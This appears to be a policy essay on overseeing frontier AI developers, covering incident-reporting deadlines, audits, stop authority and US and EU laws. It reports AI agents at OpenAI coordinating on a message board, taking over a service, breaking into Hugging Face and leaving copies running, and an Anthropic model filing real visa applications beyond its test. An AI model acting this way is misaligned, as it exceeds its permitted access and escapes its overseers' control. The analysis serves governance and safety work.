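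An outside body couldn't have carried out the shutdown faster, but its inspectors could have checked the claim that it was complete. On 19 July, responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI reported that the internal models were shut down by 23 July, then found another copy still running on 29 July. If the company didn't know where every copy was, an inspector wouldn't have known either.

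Outside bodies could have helped most with the last step. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, its president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Fortune (2026) noted at the time that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models only because it chose to search its old transcripts. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, point out that no one had previously discovered or disclosed the incidents that other developers found. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of its own and introduced a new internal reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). On 21 July, a regulator with the power to do so could have told every developer to search its records.

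The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* explains that this step needs someone outside the companies because AI failures can cross company and national borders, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

### An argument about the word "rogue"

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to describing the incident as something the agents did. They count 64 days from the first warning to the final shutdown and blame a series of decisions by OpenAI's managers. They worry that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour will end up making the company's defence for it. The Federal Trade Commission, a Senate subcommittee and several state attorneys general are among those now investigating.

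This criticism is useful because the model's behaviour doesn't explain why the evaluation continued after 27 June. Nguyen and colleagues also note that METR's report didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, or how well OpenAI had investigated and planned its fixes. But they go too far in treating behaviour as a distraction. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some of the habits behind the break-in, so fixing only the chain of command would leave those habits in place.

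### What the reporting deadlines would have changed

California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours under laws that take effect in January 2027. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

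When a reporting deadline starts matters more than whether it is 72 hours or 15 days. The table shows when a report about the OpenAI incident would have been due under different starting points. The agents first broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

| If the clock had started on | Report due after 72 hours | Report due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, when a team saw unauthorised activity | 29 May | 10 June |
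| 27 June, when a tool raised an alert | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July, when responders found that agents had taken control of a service | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face | 23 July | 4 August |

If the deadlines had run from the first sighting, even the slower one would have required a report a month before the break-in. If they had run from 20 July, the public would have learned nothing new from the reports, because OpenAI disclosed the incident the next day.

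In practice, California's reporting deadline never applied. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that state officials said the incident didn't meet the threshold for mandatory reporting. California's definition covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A law written this way will leave out most near misses, which give the earliest warning.

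If the threshold were so low that developers had to report every odd event in every test, a small state office might receive thousands of reports a month and read very few of them. A two-level system would be more sensible. Developers could send brief, standard notices of near misses, such as an agent getting out of its test environment, and full reports only of incidents that harmed somebody or nearly did.

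### Who receives a report and who may pass it on

Developers in California report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while New York's law creates an office within the state's financial regulator. California's office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the reports through a records request, but California's office will publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

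Nobody in this arrangement has to warn other developers. A yearly summary might help someone writing next year's rules, but it would come too late for a company whose agents are already using the same trick. The law could let the office send an urgent technical warning to every frontier developer without naming the company that reported the problem. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the incident, but GovAI points out that the European rules don't require an independent investigation.

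The federal government is now designing its own channel. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. The statement came after Anthropic itself reported an incident to the government. During a test, one of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed.

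The task force put Emil Michael, the defence official who had negotiated with Anthropic over military use of Claude, in charge of designing the reporting process. Anthropic is fighting his department in court and may be reluctant to send it a detailed account of Anthropic's own failures. The company did report the visa applications, so fear of reprisal hasn't silenced it. But a process that relies on developers to volunteer bad news would work better if the recipient were neither their customer nor their opponent in court.

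### Who can say no

A recipient may read a report, understand it and still be unable to do anything. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues try to expose this gap between checking a system and being able to stop it. They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person inside the organisation has the power to refuse, and who is accountable if it goes ahead?
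2. Which outsiders review the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What will the organisation do if AI systems develop new AI too quickly for people to check the results?

An acceptable answer must name a person, give the date the arrangement began, and include a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It must also describe a stop mechanism that someone has used or tested under independent observation, or admit that nobody has. That admission would be more useful than an account of the organisation's procedures.

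OpenAI's account answers the first question poorly. The technical report includes what the on-call staff advised on 27 June, but says only that the evaluations "resumed" on 7 July and doesn't name anyone who approved the restart. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause a run and who can approve a restart. On the second question, outsiders could investigate and publish afterwards but couldn't stop anything.

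For the third question, they want developers to publish how long each new generation of model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They worry about what they call review debt, which builds up when a company starts on the next model before dealing with important findings about the last one. They don't claim that checking must be faster than building. In the OpenAI incident, the agents behind most of the break-in had been trained while the message board was in use. Someone who had understood the May observation could have asked whether training should continue.

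Bank supervisors can both inspect a bank and compel it to act. A supervisor can start with a question, move up to a warning and then an order, and finally freeze a product or withdraw a licence. Everyone at the bank knows what comes next, so most problems end with the question or the warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor inside each frontier developer, paid from a pooled fund, who could halt a short published list of actions. These would include starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, and letting agents operate outside a sandbox.

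The authority to act on a warning is of little use if its holder won't use it. The Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI supervisor would face the same temptation to send another letter instead of using its strongest power, especially if stopping a training run cost the developer millions of dollars a day. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the theories behind their proposals don't show that the proposals would work.

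### When everyone expects someone else to act

A warning can also fail because too many people receive it. In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom to someone who then appeared to have a seizure. Among students who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening, and to 31% when they thought four others were.

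If five real listeners had each had a 31% chance of acting, independently of each other, the chance that at least one acted would be about 84%. That is almost the same as the chance that someone listening alone would act, so the other four would have added nothing. Five overseers who all receive the same incident report could be in this position. It can help to name a decision owner, fix in advance what triggers action, and require the recipient to respond.

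One named person, the decision owner, decides whether a run continues and signs the decision, with a deputy covering nights and holidays. The main dangers are that the owner becomes a scapegoat or stops everything to protect themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare an overcautious owner to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They want reviews to judge whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not just how things turned out.

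The people who challenge the owner also need protection. On a Toyota production line, any worker can pull a cord to stop the line without being punished. Nguyen and colleagues point out that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. The firings may discourage others from speaking up, even if the alarms weren't the reason for them.

Institutions can decide in advance what will trigger a pause. American stock exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, so nobody has to make that decision in a panic. OpenAI now has a similar rule for its most severe alerts, under which responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June, the responders had traced the alert to a real cause, the evaluation itself. The new rule would therefore probably have required them to pause, provided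 that OpenAI had classed the alert as severe.

It usually makes sense to pause when:

chance that the alert is real × harm that a pause would prevent > cost of pausing

Suppose a pause costs $100,000 and a real incident would do $50 million of damage. Pausing is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. But if $49 million of the damage would fall on other companies and the developer counts only its own $1 million, it will pause only when the chance is above 10%. An outside body should therefore have a say in setting the developer's threshold for pausing, even if only the developer can act quickly.

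A trigger covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, and a developer can set it so high that it never applies. A company may also have a good plan that its staff have never practised. The Future Society (2026) complained in its report on a 2025 meeting about preventing serious AI incidents that response capacity "exists on paper only". Unannounced quarterly drills would show whether the person on call overnight knows how to stop a run.

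American transport law has a good model for requiring the recipient of a warning to respond. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any part of it. Ninety days is far too long for a warning about agents that are already loose, but a regulator could have three days to say whether it will act, refuse or ask for more information. If the regulator missed that deadline, the person who sent the warning could take it to someone else.

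### What aviation learned about reporting

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, written by a pilot, explains why this works. He once flew into the edge of restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction, making "remain clear" sound like permission to enter. NASA had no power to punish him and no commercial interest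 in the outcome. It protected his identity, and he received limited immunity because he reported the mistake promptly. NASA keeps reports confidential but publishes the lessons for every pilot.

The public tolerates the immunity partly because it is limited. It covers only inadvertent violations, not crimes or accidents, and a pilot normally has ten days to report.

AI developers are considering something similar. The Linux Foundation has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange, where organisations could report failures to each other. A CircleID article welcomes the idea but objects that no public institution would have NASA's role and that governments would be only "non-controlling observers". It calls for confidential reports and public lessons by default, and argues that the company involved should not be the only judge of what is safe to publish.

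Aviation's voluntary reporting system would be hard to copy for two reasons. First, there are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, so removing a company's name from a report about a swarm of agents wouldn't conceal the company's identity for long. Protecting individual engineers from losing their jobs for reporting what they saw would be easier than promising whole companies immunity. Second, as a reader noted in reply to the article, air traffic controllers can see an aircraft without waiting for the pilot to report. Nobody outside an AI company has a comparable view of its internal tests, so a voluntary system would also need inspections or embedded evaluators.

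Aviation also has separate bodies for separate steps. NASA collects reports of near misses, the safety board investigates crashes, and the FAA can ground a plane. Even so, the process can fail when a regulator decides how to respond. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. China's regulator grounded the plane the next day, and the FAA did so two days after that.

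## Laws and agreements that combine the overseers

Aviation's separate bodies can work together because laws and agreements specify what each one does. Frontier AI now has its own laws and agreements. They are easiest to compare by asking who sets the standard, who checks whether a company meets it, who pays for the check, who sees the result and who can act on it. A weakness in any one of these can undermine the rest. For example, a thorough audit achieves little if nobody outside the audited company can read it.

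### The White House accord

The lightest arrangement is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six developers signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes its four points. These had no dates until the companies met the government's AI task force in December. The table matches each point to the dates that Stan reports.

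| Commitment | Date added in December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team with enough power to keep models from hacking other systems | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent outside audits | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing |
| An independent board committee to review compliance | The companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

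Each company sets its own standards, hires its own auditor and decides what to do about the findings. None of the dates is for publishing an audit or sending it to the government.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and predicted that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Nuclear operators police each other with the backing of a regulator, but the accord has no enforcement mechanism. A company that announced an audit and never had one might be sued for deceiving its customers or investors, but it could keep its promise by hiring a lenient auditor.

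The accord's main advantage is speed, since no American law requires an audit of a frontier developer before 2028. Companies and auditors will get a year of practice, and legislators can copy what works if someone publishes the results. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

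Microsoft and Amazon also build large models but aren't among the six. Microsoft did sign the Dumfries House Principles, a separate, voluntary set of ten that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make companies publish information and let the state punish them if it is false or missing. The California law has been in force since January 2026, and the New York law takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. Either state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York up to $3 million for later ones.

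The company largely sets the standard, because it writes the framework. Anyone can check the published documents for vague promises, but checking whether the company keeps them takes inside information, and neither law requires an audit. A developer only has to describe how it uses outside assessors, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. A company could comply by describing a very small role for them.

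State officials depend heavily on employees to tell them when a company breaks its own rules. SB 53 protects employees who do this, but the RAISE Act doesn't (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Other laws may protect some of them.

Disclosure in one state helps people everywhere, since anyone can read a framework published for California. Singer and colleagues want California to go further by strengthening the organisations that test and assess models, and by ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The OpenAI incident supports the second proposal, because it fell outside the state's mandatory reporting rules.

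### Required audits in Illinois

In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, each must hire an auditor every year.

Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms for the audit:

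- The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.
- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
- The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises.
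- The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

These rules would stop an auditor from owning shares in the developer, but the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. The audits in Gujarat that produced so many false readings had the same flaw. Illinois doesn't require repeat checks, rotation or a cooling-off period.

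The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with one section of the law, which covers the company's framework, its reports on new models and its public statements about risk. That section doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a company that follows a weak framework could get a good report. The audit doesn't have to cover the separate sections on incident reporting and whistleblowers.

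The law covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must explain how the company manages the risks of using them, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

But the state might not see everything the auditor wrote. The developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it sends the state only the redacted copy. DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full report. Legislators nonetheless seem to have expected the state to hold some full reports, because they exempted such reports from public records requests.

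The attorney general might be able to get the full report in a lawsuit, since the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. But officials who have to sue for an auditor's findings will usually get them too late. Illinois could fix this by letting a few officials read the full report in confidence. Liam Byrne is asking Anthropic for the same kind of access in Britain.

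### What happened to New York City's hiring audits

New York City has already tried requiring audits of software. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must check the tool for bias every year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

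For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 notices.

The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

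The city's enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city department in charge had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. Waiting for complaints was also a poor way to find violations, because rejected candidates seldom know that software was involved.

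Illinois should avoid some of these problems. Its thresholds for revenue and computing power leave a developer less room to exempt itself, the state will have very few developers to oversee, and it will publish a list of those that have registered.

However, Illinois could repeat two of the city's mistakes. Local Law 144 makes employers publish how often a tool selects candidates of each sex and race, but it doesn't set a failing result. An Illinois developer can likewise ignore its auditor's recommendations, although the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. Even with the audit documents, Illinois also needs officials who can recognise a poor audit. The comptroller's staff found far more problems than the city did at the same 32 companies.

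### Licensed private checkers

Governments could license private bodies to write the detailed rules as well as check them. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describe how this would work:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show they will achieve those outcomes.
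3. Every AI company covered by the scheme must buy oversight from one of these regulators and follow its rules.
4. The regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper or less disruptive ways to reach the same outcomes.
5. The government monitors the results and takes away the licence of any regulator that falls short.

The government wouldn't need to know the best way to make AI safe, and private regulators could pay enough to hire people who do. But companies would have a reason to choose the most lenient regulator, and only the threat of losing their licences would keep regulators strict.

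The government can't make that threat credible unless it can measure outcomes, which is hard when the outcome is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a private regulator is required to allow no more than one catastrophe per 1,000 company-years but carelessly allows ten. If it oversees six companies for ten years, it still has about a 55% chance of seeing no catastrophe. The government would have to judge the regulator by near misses or inspect its work, which takes some of the expertise the market was supposed to provide. Bova designed Vigilant Incentives to address this weakness in regulatory markets by taking money back from auditors who miss unsafe work.

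American states have borrowed parts of the idea. They use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a private body, licensed or recognised by government, that checks AI developers against set standards. Virginia's HB 797 originally proposed that a state agency license IVOs (Virginia Public Access Project, *HB797*, 2026). The enacted version, *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026), only orders a study of the idea, due by 1 November 2026. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI laws, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 if the study works as intended (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

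California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, gives a state agency until January 2028 to set out how auditors can become IVOs and how they can lose that status. The agency must consider the auditors' expertise and independence, and must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. No developer has to hire an IVO, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

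A developer might hire an auditor in case somebody sues it. Under SB 813, a court can consider that a developer was audited under a recognised standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case. A 2025 draft of the bill would have given certified developers a stronger defence against some injury claims. That would have encouraged more developers to get certified, but also to look for the easiest certificate. The final version is safer for the public, though few developers may choose to be audited under it.

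The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, an unregistered auditor can't sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The agency can investigate complaints about auditors and remove auditors from the register.

Earlier drafts of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the enacted version bans auditors from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. It also has a general rule against relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair an auditor's independence. An auditor could therefore give a company a favourable report and start negotiating for a job there as soon as the audit ends, unless the agency decides that the general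 rule forbids it.

California now has rules for auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire them. Illinois requires developers to hire auditors but doesn't register or license them. Each state would have a stronger system if it also adopted the other's law.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power over frontier models than any American state law does. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

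The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also make a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million. These powers took effect in August 2026, a year after the duties.

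The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but following the code makes it easier for developers to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the law and find another way to show it.

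The code generally requires signatories to bring in independent outside evaluators for models with systemic risk. A developer can do without them if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The second exception is understandable while qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer might qualify for it simply because it offered fees too low or access too poor to attract any.

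The Act also has a geographical limit. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but it has no inspectors who could enter a Californian data centre and stop a training run. The Act's duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the market, so it is less clear how far they apply to a research model used only internally. The Commission would have most influence over a developer that wanted to sell its next product in Europe and was therefore willing to answer questions about its earlier experiments.

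### Proposals for a federal law

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026. It would combine disclosure, audits, licensed verifiers and stop authority. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes three levels of developer. Larger developers would also have to meet the requirements for smaller ones.

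| Developer | How it qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on new models and serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Publish a safety framework, register, have a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over three years | Retain a licensed IVO for continuous assessment |

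A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so companies couldn't satisfy the law with an empty framework. The IVO could access unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

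The bill limits this emergency power. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and go to court, and Congress would receive every order. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government would therefore have to give its reasons, which it largely avoided doing when it used export controls against Anthropic in June.

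Fines would also be much larger than under state law, at up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting 90 days could cost a developer up to $90 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

The standard for the verifiers seems weaker. An IVO would assess whether a model's safeguards were good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, this standard would let a private body accept a 1% chance of $5 trillion in damage if it expected more than $50 billion in benefits. People outside the company would bear most of the damage, while much of the benefit could go to the company and its customers. Congress should decide how much risk is acceptable, or at least tell the Commerce Department to decide in public.

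CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including its audit requirement. However, Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation. Unless the bill becomes law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a stricter law in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

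Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture". Large companies sometimes welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors more. If complying costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue but only 0.05% for one with $10 billion. A waiting period could also protect the leading company, because a rival that caught up would have to wait as well.

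But a rule that suits Anthropic might still be a good rule. Thresholds like those in the FRONTIER Act would spare most small companies, and a government that could block training could block Anthropic's too. A more serious danger is that the developers end up writing the standard because they know the most about the subject. People also move easily between the companies and the bodies that shape the rules. Of the contributors to Singer and colleagues' report on SB 53, one has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic and a third has joined OpenAI.

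Civil society groups want to prevent this by having the government set the standards. In a letter to Senate leaders in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, called for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards that companies don't write.

They are right about who should have the final say, but officials would still have to work out what to require. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain very difficult to build. A government could start with requirements it can already define, such as monitoring every test in which a model tries to hack something, and leave less certain questions to frameworks that companies write and officials approve.

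### Where the rules collide

The first audits under the White House accord may begin in early 2027, before any state has recognised an AI auditor. Illinois requires audits from 2028, but California's register of auditors may not open until 2029. Illinois also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist for the safety of frontier models.

The laws also differ in their definitions, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the European threshold but below the American ones. Lawyers have even disagreed about how New York defines catastrophic risk. In July, Latham & Watkins described New York's definition as consistent with the Illinois one, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gave New York's threshold as 100 people. New York changed its law after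 passing it, which may explain the disagreement.

A serious incident could require a company to file separate reports with three states and the European Union, each with its own form and deadline, while its experts are still trying to stop the model. A single form that goes to every regulator would save the experts time. Confidentiality terms can also leave regulators with too little information. An auditor working in Illinois may discover something that California regulators need to know, but the developer's terms may prevent the auditor from telling them.

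There are also fewer independent checks than there are laws. California, New York and Illinois all rely on a framework that the developer writes, and the developer can publish much the same one in each. If the framework leaves out a danger, officials in all three states may miss it.

Some of the laws try to reduce duplication. SB 813 requires California's agency to accept audits from similar schemes where practicable. Illinois can let developers comply with a federal rule instead of its own law if the rule is at least roughly as strict and includes independent audits. This saves money, but a flawed audit can mislead everyone who relies on it. States could share the parts of an audit that confirm facts, such as whether a company published its framework, and each examine a different danger more closely.

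### Whether federal law should override the states

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from setting their own rules for frontier developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

So far, the differences between state laws are a mild inconvenience. Latham & Watkins expects developers that already comply with California's and New York's laws to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. The burden would be heavier if 20 states each required a different audit.

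The shortage of experts is a better reason for a single federal system, since a dozen state offices competing for the same few people would probably all be understaffed. A federal agency can also use classified information about weapons and act against a developer anywhere in the country. There is also a democratic argument, since a model made in California affects people in Ohio, who can vote for Congress but not for California's legislature.

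The main argument against a federal override of state laws is that the federal agency might fail. If the companies captured it, or a president left it understaffed, no state could pass stronger rules. States have also acted faster than Congress. California passed SB 53 in 2025, and New York and Illinois then built on it. If an override had been in place at the start of 2025, Illinois couldn't have added audits.

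Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories therefore want a federal floor, meaning a minimum that states can exceed. This would keep the states as a backup but still allow a patchwork of stricter state laws. The FRONTIER Act offers a partial compromise by letting state attorneys general receive reports and enforce the federal rules. That would help if federal officials were too timid to sue, but not if the rules were too weak.

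The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, and licensing the first verifiers could take longer. If the bill overrode state laws as soon as it passed, developers could spend months with neither state nor federal requirements in force. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in place until the federal system has licensed verifiers and received its first audits.

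The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But the accord with the six companies isn't a law, so it can't override state laws. It would also be a poor replacement for laws that at least let states punish a company for breaking its commitments. Overriding state laws is worth considering if states get a working federal regulator in exchange.

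### The arrangements compared

When the OpenAI incident happened, no American law gave an outsider standing access to OpenAI's logs. The FRONTIER Act would come closest to filling that gap, because a verifier could have seen the logs and the Commerce Secretary could have suspended the model. According to the sponsors' summary, the Act would also treat a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt, unlike the laws in California and Illinois.

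Even so, the verifier would have had to understand the agents' message board better than OpenAI's staff did. The secretary could have acted only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and a few odd messages between agents probably wouldn't have met that standard. A verifier that could order a pause of a few days on weaker evidence would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in.

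| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who pays for the check | Who sees the result | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | Each company | Its own team and an auditor it hires | The company | The company, with no date for publication | The company |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Each company, on subjects the law lists | State officials and anyone who reads the published documents | The company for its own tests, the state for enforcement | The public sees frameworks and model reports, and the state also sees incident reports | The state, through fines |
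| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Each company, on subjects the law lists | An auditor the company hires | The company | The company sees everything, the state and public a redacted copy | The state, through fines |
| Regulatory markets (proposal) | The government for outcomes, private regulators for detailed rules | A licensed private regulator | The company | The private regulator, and the government as far as it inspects | The private regulator, and the government by withdrawing its licence |
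| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state agency, for auditors only | A recognised or registered auditor, if a company wants one | The company | The company, unless another law requires more | The state, against auditors only |
| EU AI Act | The law, with details in the Code of Practice | The company, outside evaluators and the AI Office | The company and the EU | The AI Office, with less for the public | The Commission, by fining a company or restricting its model |
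| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | The Commerce Department for minimum requirements, each company for the rest | Auditors, and licensed verifiers at the largest companies | Mainly the company | Verifiers see full records, the government and public a redacted audit report | The Commerce Secretary by suspending a model, federal and state attorneys general through fines |
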